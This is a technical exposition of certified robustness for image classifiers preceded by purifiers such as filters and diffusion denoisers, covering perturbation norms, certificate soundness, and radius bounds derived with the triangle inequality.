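# Certified robustness of classifiers that include a preprocessing or purification stage

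## What a certificate for a purified classifier claims

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input to cause a classifier to give a wrong answer. In a photograph, the change can be too slight for a person to notice. One family of defences cleans every input before the classifier receives it. The cleaning may be a blur, JPEG compression, a trained denoiser, a projection onto a set of plausible inputs, or a pass through a diffusion model, which has learned to turn random noise into realistic images in many small steps. The cleaning stage is the purifier P, and the classifier that receives its output is the downstream classifier f. Together they form the pipeline h(x) = f(P(x)).

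A certificate for this pipeline is a proof that the prediction h(x) stays the same under every perturbation up to a stated size. Many purification defences have no such proof and have only been shown to withstand the attacks their designers tried. Evidence about a pipeline's robustness comes in four kinds: proofs that add distances, theorems about the distribution of the data, statistical certificates from repeated sampling, and attacks, which give an upper bound on robustness.

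### The pipeline and its attacker

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe many such defences as a trained classifier behind a preprocessor whose output stays close to its input, P(x) ≈ x. This is roughly true for a mild filter and a clean image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to a small perturbation δ and reports that full recovery of the clean image, P(x + δ) ≈ x, was uncommon. More often, the purifier weakened the perturbation or turned it toward a consistent direction. A proof therefore has to bound what remains of the perturbation after purification, or treat h as a single function and ignore how P works.

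The proof covers only the attackers described by its threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For the certificates considered here, the attacker's goal is to make the classifier output any wrong class. The attacker can add δ, of size at most ε (the attack budget), to the raw input before purification, but cannot edit the purified input P(x) directly or change the weights of either network.

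The attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the purifier and the architecture and parameters of f. This white-box setting follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when its whole design is public. The only thing the attacker doesn't know is the random noise that some purifiers draw afresh for each input, though the attacker does know its distribution. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. White-box testing remains the usual choice, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures robustness most accurately. A certificate meets this standard automatically because it covers every δ within the budget, however the attacker found it and however much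 computing that took.

A certificate for the downstream classifier f alone does not certify the full pipeline against perturbations of size ε, even if its radius is larger than ε. The perturbation is measured in the raw input, and the purifier can enlarge it before it reaches f. Suppose the purifier rounds each pixel of a grey image to 0 (black) or 1 (white), and an image has a hundred pixels with value 0.49. An attacker can raise all of them to 0.51, which moves the raw input by a Euclidean distance of only 0.2. Those pixels now round to 1 instead of 0, so f receives an image at a distance of 10 from the one it would have received.

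### Measuring a perturbation

Write δ as a list of d numbers, δ₁ to δ_d, one for each value in the input. Four measures of its size recur:

- l1, the sum of the absolute values, |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|
- l2, the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)
- l∞, the largest single change, max |δᵢ|
- l0, the number of entries that are not zero

The l1, l2, l∞ and l0 norms of δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) are 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 2. An l∞ attacker may alter every pixel a little, whereas an l0 attacker may alter a few pixels as much as the format allows. The l0 budget is a whole number, written e. Image papers usually scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 means eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

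The l0 count depends on the unit. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, count a colour pixel once, whether the attacker changes one of its three colour channels or all of them. They note that other authors count each channel separately. Under the pixel count, a budget of 8 lets the attacker change up to 24 channel values. In text, the unit can be a character or a token, which is the word or word fragment that a language model takes as one symbol. A certificate for two changed tokens does not cover two changed characters, because changing one character can change how the tokenizer splits the text around it.

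Insertions are a separate problem. For two sequences of the same length, the l0 count is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. If an attacker inserts an x at the front of "abcdef" and deletes the last letter to keep the length, the result, "xabcde", differs from the original at all six positions after only two edits. Without the deletion, the lengths differ and the Hamming distance is undefined. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) make this objection for malware, where attackers routinely add bytes to a program instead of overwriting them. They certify robustness under edit distance, the smallest number of deletions, insertions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another, and reach a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 byte edits on a malware detector. *AdaptDel* (2025) applies certificates of the same type to text. A guarantee for e substitutions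 does not imply either kind of certificate, and the l0 guarantees in later sections all cover only substitutions.

None of these measures closely matches what real attackers do. A small rotation of a photograph preserves its meaning but changes nearly every pixel value, often by more than any budget in the literature allows. Carlini and colleagues concede that l_p budgets are highly limited, but defend them as well-defined. They argue that robustness within these budgets does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but that a system without it will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too.

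### The triangle inequality

The next section covers proofs that add the distance the attacker moves the input to the distance the purifier moves it. These proofs require the triangle inequality, ‖a + b‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + ‖b‖. For example, two steps of length 1 and 2 must end at most 3 from the start. The l_p norm, (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), satisfies this inequality for every p ≥ 1, as does l∞.

The l0 count also satisfies the triangle inequality, because an entry of a + b can be nonzero only if that entry of a or of b is nonzero. But l0 is not strictly a norm, because it does not scale with δ. Halving every entry of δ halves its l2 length and leaves its l0 count unchanged. This matters for purifiers that spread a perturbation over more pixels. A filter that replaces each pixel by the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood turns one changed pixel of size 1 into nine changed pixels of size 1/9, which reduces the perturbation's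 l2 length to a third but raises its l0 count from 1 to 9. An argument that a filter makes perturbations smaller may therefore hold in one measure and fail in another.

The fractional measures, with 0 < p < 1, lie between l0 and l1 and are called quasi-norms because they violate the triangle inequality. With p = 1/2, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1, but their sum (1, 1) has size (1 + 1)² = 4. Leaving out the final root fixes this. The p-th power, Σ|δᵢ|^p, gives 1, 1 and 2 for the same three vectors, and it obeys the inequality in general because t^p is concave and starts at zero, so (s + t)^p ≤ s^p + t^p. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, build their certificates on this p-th-power distance, then convert a radius r to r^(1/p) in the quasi-norm. They describe fractional budgets as a soft version of l0, in which the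 attacker can change some pixels completely and others slightly, with slight changes using less of the budget. Attacks with such budgets had not appeared in practice when they wrote.

### Converting between norms

A certificate in one norm covers an attack in another norm whenever the certified ball contains everything the attacker can reach. For an input with d values, the l2 length is at most √d times the l∞ length. It is never more than the l1 length. If each value lies between 0 and 1, then e changed values produce an l2 distance of at most √e, since each contributes at most 1 to the sum of squares. The largest l2 distances that follow for some common budgets are these:

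| Attack budget | Input | Largest l2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| l1, ε = 1 | any | 1 |
| l∞, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 image, 3,072 values | 1.74 |
| l∞, ε = 4/255 | colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, 150,528 values | 6.09 |
| l0, e = 8 values | values in [0, 1] | 2.83 |
| l0, e = 8 colour pixels | 24 values in [0, 1] | 4.90 |

An l2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8, according to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

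The conversions give weaker guarantees in the opposite direction. An l2 certificate of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 covers l∞ attacks up to 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255. On a 224 × 224 image, the same certificate covers only about a third of one brightness step, so it rules out no l∞ attack that can be saved in an ordinary image file. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) accordingly reports no useful l∞ certificates at the scale of ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs. An l∞ certificate cannot be usefully converted into an l0 one, because an l0 attacker may move a single pixel through its whole range.

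Radii converted from one norm to another are valid but often smaller than necessary. The perturbations around an input that leave the prediction unchanged form a single region, which is rarely a ball. In *UniCR*, Hong, Wang and Hong search the boundary of the region they can certify for the point with the smallest l1, l2 or l∞ norm, depending on the attack. A radius measured this way can be larger than a converted one.

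### Radius, soundness and tightness

The certified radius R at an input x is a distance within which the prediction provably does not change. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, state two conditions. The radius is *sound* if every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R receives the same prediction as x. A sound radius is also *complete* if every larger radius would include some x′ with a different prediction, so that R is exactly the distance to the nearest change of class. A certificate must be sound but need not be complete.

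For a two-class linear classifier that decides by the sign of w·x + b, the exact certified radius is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, the distance from x to the dividing plane. If a linear filter P(x) = Ax comes first, the same formula applies to the whole pipeline with Aᵀw in place of w. Exact answers soon require much more computation beyond such cases. Li and colleagues call a method "complete" if, whenever it fails to certify a fixed radius ε, an adversarial example exists within that radius. Complete verification is NP-complete for the commonly used ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. In their survey, complete methods handled networks of about 100,000 neurons with special training and about 10,000 without it. A diffusion purifier runs a far larger network, often many times per image.

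Practical certificates for pipelines are therefore sound but incomplete. If the certified radius is R = 0.5, the prediction may change at 0.51 or stay the same up to 5, and the certificate does not show which.

A certificate's tightness is how close it comes to the true distance, but the word also has a weaker sense that matters for purifiers. Some methods treat the pipeline as a black box and use only one measured quantity, p_A, the probability that it returns the leading class on a randomly perturbed copy of x. Many different classifiers share the same p_A at x. For Gaussian noise and l2, Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius holds for all of these classifiers and that, for any perturbation beyond it, at least one of them changes its prediction. Such a certificate is black-box tight, meaning that no larger radius follows from p_A alone. Earlier bounds for the same noise were loose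 even in this sense. But the classifier that fails just outside the radius is a hypothetical worst case, with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, and the actual pipeline may be much more robust. Proving that it is requires further information about f, P or the data.

Certificates also differ in whether they can be wrong. A deterministic certificate is always sound in exact arithmetic, but rounding in real computers can break this, as a later section describes. A probabilistic certificate is based on random samples and is wrong with probability at most α. Cohen and colleagues set α = 0.001, and so does *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), whose method adds noise to the input, removes it with a diffusion model and then classifies the result. This α bounds the probability that the certifier's own sampling produces a false certificate,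 not the fraction of attacks that succeed. Over 500 test images, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5. A correct certificate covers every perturbation inside its radius.

For a randomized pipeline, the certificate applies to the class that would win a vote over infinitely many random copies. In use, the system takes a vote over a finite number of copies and abstains when the result is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius may still bring the vote near a tie and force frequent abstentions without invalidating the certificate.

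### A stable prediction and a correct one

The definition of R does not refer to the true class. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, and that the prediction at x may already be wrong. Their example is a classifier that gives the same class with probability 0.75 whatever the input. Every input receives a certificate, although the classifier is useless. An input that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate for the wrong class, so a certificate is not evidence that an input is clean. They conclude from this that certified defences may amount to security theatre.

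That conclusion is too strong if one knows the attacker's budget ε. Suppose a system receives an input z, which may be a clean input x altered within that budget, and certifies it with radius R ≥ ε. Then x lies within R of z, so h(z) = h(x), and any attack left the prediction unchanged. The classifier h may still be wrong about x, but that is a question of ordinary accuracy. The step from "z is near x" to "x is near z" requires a symmetric distance, such as l_p or l0. *AdaptDel* notes that an edit distance is not symmetric if it counts deletions but not insertions, or the reverse.

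Researchers combine the two questions in certified accuracy at ε, which is the share of test inputs that the pipeline classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. A misclassified input does not count toward this share, however large its radius. Levine and Feizi, in their work on ablation, mark such cases "not applicable". The measure needs true labels, so it describes a test set rather than a new input.

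On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues obtained certified accuracies of 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. They chose the best noise level for each radius, so these figures come from different models, and a user has to pick one model. Ordinary accuracy fell from 67% for the model used at radius 0.5 to 44% for the one used at 3.0. A small test sample also makes certified accuracy less precise. The 2025 diffusion method was evaluated on 100 ImageNet images, so each image counts for one percentage point and a result near 50% has a standard error of about five points.

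### Bounds from below and from above

Fix the pipeline, the norm, the budget ε and the test set. The true robust accuracy is the share of inputs that h classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute it for a large network, but two measurable quantities enclose it:

certified accuracy at ε ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any given attack within ε

The left side holds because each input counted towards certified accuracy has a proof that no perturbation succeeds. The right side holds because an input on which an attack succeeds is not robust, while an input on which it fails may still be vulnerable to a better one, since an attack tries only some perturbations. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas a defender has to rule out all of them. They examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference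 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and broke six completely and one partly. For a fixed pipeline, new attacks can only lower the upper bound, and new proofs can only raise the lower bound.

The gap between the certified radius and the smallest change found by an attack can be wide. Levine and Feizi tested their ablation defence, which classifies many copies of an image with most of the pixels removed, on the MNIST handwritten digits. The median certified radius was 8 pixels, while the attacks they tried had to change a median of about 31. The true median lies somewhere between.

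Diffusion purifiers often have only the upper bound on robust accuracy, which comes from testing against attacks. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet against AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, at an l∞ budget of 4/255. This is 2.07 percentage points above the previous best, but it does not prove that the prediction for any single image is robust. The purifier is also random, so a certificate for its majority vote would not apply to quite the same prediction as the score. An l2 certificate would need a radius of about 6.09 to cover the same budget on a 224 × 224 image. In the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, the largest radius was half that, at which certified accuracy had already fallen to 12%.

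## Certified radii from adding distances

The simplest certificate for a pipeline builds on one that the downstream classifier f already has. Suppose f gives the same class to every input within distance R of a clean input x. If the purifier P maps every attacked input x + δ to within R of x, then f gives all the purified inputs that class and the attack fails. The proof needs only a bound on ‖P(x + δ) − x‖, which follows from the triangle inequality and a few facts about P.

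Any method that certifies f alone can supply R. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes one that uses the margin m(x), the score of the leading class minus the highest other score. If moving the input by an l2 distance t moves the vector of class scores by at most Kt, the gap between any two scores changes by at most √2·Kt. The leading class therefore cannot change while t < m(x)/(√2·K). A margin of 3 with K = 2 gives a radius of about 1.06.

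### When f has a certificate at the clean input

Write z = x + δ for the attacked input, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. If P never moves an input further than the displacement bound ρ, then

‖P(z) − x‖ ≤ ‖P(z) − z‖ + ‖z − x‖ ≤ ρ + ε

This is at most R whenever ε ≤ R − ρ, so the pipeline h has a certified radius of R − ρ at x. The same inequality with δ = 0 shows that h(x) = f(x), so h keeps the class that f gives to the clean image. If ρ is larger than R, the argument proves nothing.

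A Lipschitz constant L for the purifier allows a different route, through P(x) instead of z:

‖P(z) − x‖ ≤ ‖P(z) − P(x)‖ + ‖P(x) − x‖ ≤ Lε + ‖P(x) − x‖

Solving for ε gives a radius of (R − ‖P(x) − x‖)/L. The displacement ‖P(x) − x‖ depends only on the clean image x, so the certifier can measure it instead of proving a bound for all inputs. The hard part is bounding L, which the next section discusses.

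If f is certified at P(x) rather than at x, the displacement disappears. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, prove this for a network split into two parts. If the later part's prediction is constant within distance R of P(x), and the earlier part stretches distances by at most a factor of L, then the whole network's prediction is constant within R/L of x. They built the earlier part from layers that preserve length, so that L = 1, and obtained R by adding noise only after those layers. On CIFAR-10 this cut the time to certify an image from about 12 seconds to 8, with performance losses of 1.5% to 5.9% depending on the noise level.

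A recovery error η(ε) bounds ‖P(x + δ) − x‖ directly, so the pipeline keeps its prediction for every ε with η(ε) ≤ R. This is the general form of the argument, because a displacement bound gives η(ε) = ε + ρ and a Lipschitz constant L gives η(ε) = Lε + ‖P(x) − x‖. A theorem about a particular purifier may give a much smaller η(ε) than either. A later section covers such theorems for diffusion models.

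All these bounds have to hold for every input the attacker can produce, and for every random draw if the purifier is random, so bounding the average distance is not enough. *Consistency Purification* (2024) bounds the probability that purification moves an image further than r by the average distance divided by r. If the average is 0.1, up to a third of images could move further than 0.3. The average is also computed on clean images, but an attacker can look for inputs that P moves unusually far.

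### When f has a certificate only at the purified input

A deployed system receives z and doesn't have x. It can compute P(z) and certify f there, with radius R. To rule out that an attack changed the output, it needs h to give the same class to every input z′ within ε of z. The path from P(z) to P(z′) now has three steps:

‖P(z′) − P(z)‖ ≤ ‖P(z′) − z′‖ + ‖z′ − z‖ + ‖z − P(z)‖ ≤ ρ + ε + ρ

The certified radius at z is therefore R − 2ρ. Measuring the displacement at z improves the radius to R − ρ − ‖P(z) − z‖. The remaining ρ bounds the displacement at z′, which the system cannot measure because z′ stands for every input in the ball.

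A weaker claim does not need that ρ. If ε ≤ R − ‖P(z) − z‖, then x itself lies within R of P(z), so f(x) = f(P(z)). The system therefore gives the received input the same label that f would give the clean image without purification. This label may differ from h(x), because P might move x across a class boundary.

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) gives the bound with two displacements for a purifier that replaces an image with a nearby output of a generative network. The system searches for the nearest output by gradient descent and rejects the image if the output it finds is ρ or more away. Every accepted image therefore moves by less than ρ, even if the search misses the nearest output. By the triangle inequality, two accepted images at a distance ε have purified versions at most 2ρ + ε apart. A certificate for this system would cover only accepted inputs,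 since an attacker could still cause a rejection.

Jalal and colleagues used the inequality to build an attack that searches for two generated images within 2ρ + ε of each other that f classifies differently. The attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%. The displacement bound held throughout, but f was not stable over that distance. They then trained a classifier on such pairs, which raised accuracy under attack on MNIST from 91.88% to 96.26% at an l2 budget of 1.5. The 96.26% figure is still an upper bound on robustness.

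Here are the formulas with R = 1.0 throughout:

| Known about the purifier | Where f has radius R | Radius of h | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.3 | x | R − ρ | 0.7 |
| L = 0.5 and ‖P(x) − x‖ = 0.3 | x | (R − ‖P(x) − x‖)/L | 1.4 |
| L = 0.5 | P(x) | R/L | 2.0 |
| η(ε) = 0.1 + 0.5ε | x | largest ε with η(ε) ≤ R | 1.8 |
| ρ = 0.3 | P(z) | R − 2ρ | 0.4 |
| ρ = 0.3 and ‖P(z) − z‖ = 0.1 | P(z) | R − ρ − ‖P(z) − z‖ | 0.6 |

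### Why a displacement bound cannot prove a benefit

The radii based on ρ are all smaller than the 1.0 that f has without a purifier. No guarantee based on ρ alone can exceed f's true radius, because it must also hold for a purifier that returns its input unchanged. That purifier satisfies every displacement bound and makes h identical to f.

Contraction and recovery bounds can exclude the case where P returns the attacked input unchanged, so they can certify a radius larger than R. With R = 1.0 and a clean displacement ‖P(x) − x‖ of 0.3, the Lipschitz formula gives a radius larger than R when L < 0.7. In general, the condition is L < 1 − ‖P(x) − x‖/R. A recovery bound certifies a larger radius if η(ε) ≤ R for some ε > R, which means that purification moves images attacked at distance ε closer to x.

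A small L is easy to obtain but often useless. For example, halving every pixel value gives L = 0.5. But a CIFAR-10 image with an average pixel value of 0.5 has an l2 length of at least 27.7, so halving moves it by at least 13.9, and the formula with R = 1.0 gives no certificate. Certifying f at P(x) does not help either, because halved images of different classes are half as far apart and f's radius shrinks with them. Zeng and colleagues make this argument for any rescaling of the earlier part of a network. Contraction helps only if it shrinks perturbations more than it shrinks the differences f uses to tell classes apart.

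A displacement bound also conflicts with a purifier's purpose. Since P moves z by at most ρ, the purified image stays at least ‖δ‖ − ρ away from x. To undo every perturbation of size ε, a purifier needs ρ ≥ ε, and then R − ρ ≥ ε requires R ≥ 2ε. A displacement certificate can therefore cover at most half of R if the purifier can remove the whole attack. Nguyen and colleagues observed this conflict in diffusion purifiers, where keeping the purified image too close to the attacked one caused purification to rebuild the perturbation. Their method aims to keep the distance between the two images within a lower and an upper limit.

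An early experiment shows that the displacement formula can give a bound well above the actual distance. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) used synthetic letters from a known generating process, so attacked letters could be projected back onto the set of possible letters. The projection almost always returned the original image x, which means it moved the attacked image by about ‖δ‖. The triangle inequality then bounds the final distance to x by 2‖δ‖, but the actual distance was close to zero. The projection kept the font and the letter fixed at their true values, which a real defence would not know.

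### Counting changed coordinates

The same subtraction works for l0, where distances are whole numbers. If f tolerates 5 changed pixels around x and P rewrites at most 3 pixels of any input, then h tolerates 2. If f's certificate holds only around P(z), the subtraction gives 5 − 2·3 = −1, so there is no certificate for h.

The count can be refined, because rewriting an attacked pixel does not add a new error. Suppose the attacker changes e pixels. The purifier restores c of them to their clean values and damages k pixels that the attacker had left alone. The purified image then differs from x in exactly

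e − c + k

pixels. An attacked pixel that P rewrites to another wrong value still counts once. For example, let the attacker change 4 pixels, and let P spend its 3 rewrites on restoring 2 of them and damaging 1 clean pixel. The purified image has 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 wrong pixels, which f tolerates, although the plain sum 4 + 3 = 7 exceeds 5.

A certificate must use the largest value of e − c + k over all attacks on e pixels, where c is the number of pixels the purifier restores and k is the number it damages. If we know only that the purifier makes at most 3 rewrites, the worst case is c = 0 and k = 3, which gives e + 3. The purifier provably helps only if it restores more pixels than it damages under every attack of that size. Counting restored pixels on tested attacks doesn't prove this.

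Contraction, which worked for l2, is nearly useless for l0. If L < 1 for all pairs of inputs, then two inputs that differ in one pixel have purified versions that differ in fewer than one pixel, which means they are identical. Changing one pixel at a time can turn any image into any other, so P must map every image to the same output. A useful l0 guarantee therefore has to describe what P does around particular clean images, which makes it a recovery bound.

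Ordinary filters have the opposite problem. The 3 × 3 mean filter described earlier has L = 9 under l0, and it alters most pixels of a clean photograph. Even if the classifier were certified for 5 pixels at P(x), the pipeline's certified radius would be 5/9, which rounds down to zero.

### How tight the subtraction is

In one dimension, the formulas are exact. If the clean input is x = 0 and f gives class A up to 1.0 and class B beyond it, then R = 1.0. If P adds 0.3 to every input, h changes class just beyond 0.7, which is R − ρ. If instead P(z) = 0.3 + 0.5z, then L = 0.5, P moves the clean input by 0.3, and h changes class just beyond 1.4.

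To reach the factor of two at observed inputs, a purifier must move neighbouring inputs in opposite directions. Suppose the system receives z = 0, P sends it to −0.3, and f changes class at 0.7, so that the radius of f at P(z) is R = 1.0. Let P(z′) = −0.3 + 2.5z′ for z′ between 0 and 0.4, and P(z′) = z′ + 0.3 beyond that. No input moves by more than ρ = 0.3, and h changes class just beyond 0.4, which is R − 2ρ. All these examples extend to images if the line is taken as one direction in pixel space. The radii are therefore black-box tight, given only R, ρ and L.

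This purifier stretches some distances by a factor of 2.5. A purifier that shifted every input by the same vector of length 0.3 would leave all distances between inputs unchanged, so the certificate at P(z) would keep its full radius of 1.0. The radius shrinks by 2ρ because the purifier may move two inputs differently.

Real pipelines usually do better than the worst case, which requires the attacker to push toward the nearest class boundary, the purifier to push the same way, and the boundary to lie exactly at R. The last condition is plausible, since Cohen and colleagues show that their smoothing certificate is exact for every two-class linear classifier. But the two pushes are unlikely to align. If the purifier's displacement is perpendicular to δ, the total displacement is √(ε² + ρ²), and with R = 1.0 and ρ = 0.3 the pipeline is robust up to ε = 0.95 instead of 0.7.

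Measurements of actual purifiers support this only in part. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* often found that purifiers weaken perturbations, and in those cases the sum ε + ρ is too pessimistic. But when a purifier turns perturbations in a consistent direction, an attacker can learn that direction and line it up with a class boundary. The measurements also show that mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG compression stay close to their inputs, while diffusion purifiers make larger structured changes even to clean images, so their ρ is likely to use up most or all of R.

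### Stages bounded in different norms

The sums above need all distances in one norm. If the attack, the purifier and f have bounds in different norms, the order in which the bounds are converted and combined matters. One example is a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, an l∞ attacker, a purifier that moves inputs by at most 0.3 in l2, and an f with an l2 radius of 1.0.

Converting the attack into l2 multiplies ε by √3,072, or about 55.4. The condition becomes 55.4ε + 0.3 ≤ 1.0, which allows ε up to 0.0126, or about 3.2/255. Converting the other two quantities into l∞ instead gives f a radius of 1.0/55.4 = 0.018, but the purifier's displacement stays at 0.3 because it may fall entirely on one pixel value. Subtracting the displacement from the radius gives a negative number, so this conversion certifies nothing. It is better to convert only the attack, into the norm in which f is certified.

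Sometimes neither order works. Suppose P changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 and f has an l2 radius of 1.0. The purifier's l2 displacement can reach 1.74, which exceeds R even without an attack. A mild filter that changes every pixel slightly can have this problem even though each change is barely visible.

### The budgets of two published purifiers

Some recent purifiers have an explicit displacement bound because they clip their output to a ball around the input. Two examples show what the formula would require of f. Neither paper claims such a certificate, and both report accuracy under attack.

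*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) moves each CIFAR-10 image toward a nearby image that a denoising network can reconstruct with little error. After each step, it projects the image into an l2 ball around the received image. The ball's radius ρ is between 2 and 3, and the l2 attack budget ε is 1. By the displacement formula, f would need a certified radius of ρ + ε at the clean image, which is 3 to 4 times the attack budget. If f had a certificate only at the purified image, it would need a radius of 2ρ + ε, or 5 to 7 times the budget.

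They test two other attacks against the same l2 ball. An l∞ budget of 8/255 allows an l2 distance of up to 1.74, and an l1 budget of 12 allows up to √12 = 3.46, which the attacker reaches by moving twelve pixel values through their whole range. With ρ = 3, f would need l2 radii of 4.74 and 6.46 at the clean image. They also prove a recovery theorem under idealised conditions, but it concerns a local peak of the network's learned density. It doesn't bound the distance to the clean image, so it cannot serve as η(ε).

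Accuracy under attack moved the opposite way from the formula. The attack was BPDA, which runs the purifier as usual but treats it as the identity when it computes gradients. At an l∞ budget of 8/255, the results were:

| Purification radius ρ (l2) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step BPDA attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 69.08% |

A larger ρ lowers the certificate but lets the purifier move images further to remove the perturbation, which could explain the rise, as could a weaker attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attributes BPDA's poor results on diffusion purifiers to their distance from the identity, and a purifier that may move images further can also be further from the identity. Hoang and colleagues increased the attack to 200 steps on 1,000 images, and accuracy at ρ = 3 stayed between 63.9%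 and 67.9% for the three norms. More steps do not correct a poor gradient, so this result does not settle which explanation is right.

*ZeroPur* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the classifier's own features to move an image toward, and then beyond, its blurred version, changing each pixel value by at most 1.25 times the l∞ attack budget. Liu, Yang and colleagues call it essential that this purification radius be at least as large as the attack radius. This is the condition ρ ≥ ε derived above for removing the attack completely, but it does not guarantee any robustness. With ρ = 1.25ε, the purified image may lie up to 2.25ε from the clean one, so for ε = 8/255, f would need an l∞ radius of 18/255.

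Their measurements on CIFAR-10 at that budget loosely support the condition. Accuracy under attack was 34.71% when the purification radius was half the attack radius, 65.87% at three quarters, 70.27% when the two were equal and 65.96% at twice. Most of the gain came before the condition held, perhaps because f can still classify correctly when the perturbation is only partly removed. Accuracy also depended heavily on the attack. At their standard setting, Liu and colleagues report 69.62% against AutoAttack but only 39.48% against a 40-step BPDA attack.

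### Certificates at neighbouring inputs

The subtraction also transfers a certificate from one input to another without any purifier. Suppose a classifier has a certified radius r₂ at x₂, and x₁ lies within that radius. Any x′ within r₂ − ‖x₂ − x₁‖ of x₁ is within r₂ of x₂ and so has the same class. The radius at x₁ is therefore at least

r′ = r₂ − ‖x₂ − x₁‖

Cullen, Montague and colleagues, in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (2022), call this the transitivity of certificates. If x₁ has a certified radius of 0.5 and a neighbour x₂ at distance 0.3 has a certified radius of 0.9, the radius at x₁ rises to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The earlier, weaker claim about purified inputs is the case where the neighbour is the purifier's output, x₂ = P(z).

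The method searches for a good neighbour by gradient ascent, using certificates from randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise. It also combines two neighbours whose certified balls overlap, and it takes into account that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which can put the nearest point of a ball's surface out of the attacker's reach. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the combined method enlarged the radius for more than 80% of images, by 5% on average. Certification took 1.1 to 8.0 seconds per image instead of 0.12.

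Gaussian smoothing limits how much a single neighbour can add to a certified radius. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) restates a lemma by Salman and colleagues: if p(x) is the probability of a class at x under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Because the smoothing radius is computed from this quantity, with exact probabilities the radius at a neighbour x₂ can exceed the radius at x₁ by at most ‖x₂ − x₁‖. Subtracting that distance from the radius at x₂ therefore removes any gain.

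The part of the improvement due to one neighbour therefore comes from estimating the probabilities with finite samples, 1,000 per image in these experiments. Some estimates are favourable by chance, and a search over many neighbours tends to select those. If each certificate is wrong with probability at most α, the guaranteed bound for the best of M certificates is only Mα, so a sound version has to use a smaller α for each. The lemma does not rule out gains from overlapping balls or from the limits on pixel values.

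For other kinds of certificate, a neighbour can validly increase the certified radius at x₁ whenever its own radius underestimates the true distance to the nearest change of class by less than the radius at x₁ does. This true distance also has Lipschitz constant 1, so no neighbour can improve a certificate that is already exact at x₁.

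## Proving how far a purifier's output can move

The formulas above require either a Lipschitz constant L for the purifier or a bound on the distance between P(x + δ) and P(x). For simple filters, L can be calculated exactly. For a trained denoiser, the easily computed bounds are usually far too large. The alternatives are to restrict the network's design, bound its output only near one image, or smooth it with random noise.

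### Filters, projections and clipping

A linear purifier P(x) = Ax turns a perturbation δ into Aδ, so its Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. In the l2 norm, this factor is the largest singular value of A, also called its spectral norm.

An orthogonal projection onto a subspace has L = 1 in l2. It keeps the part of δ that lies in the subspace and removes the perpendicular part. A perturbation in a random direction loses most of its length if the subspace has few dimensions compared with the input, but an attacker who knows the subspace can choose a δ that lies entirely inside it, which the projection leaves unchanged.

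A purifier's Lipschitz constant L can be much larger in one norm than in another. For example, a purifier might project a CIFAR-10 image onto a single pattern that has half its squared length on one pixel value and the rest spread evenly over the other 3,071. If an attacker changes every input value by ε, with signs that match the pattern, the first pixel value changes by about 28ε after projection. L is therefore 1 in l2 but about 28 in l∞.

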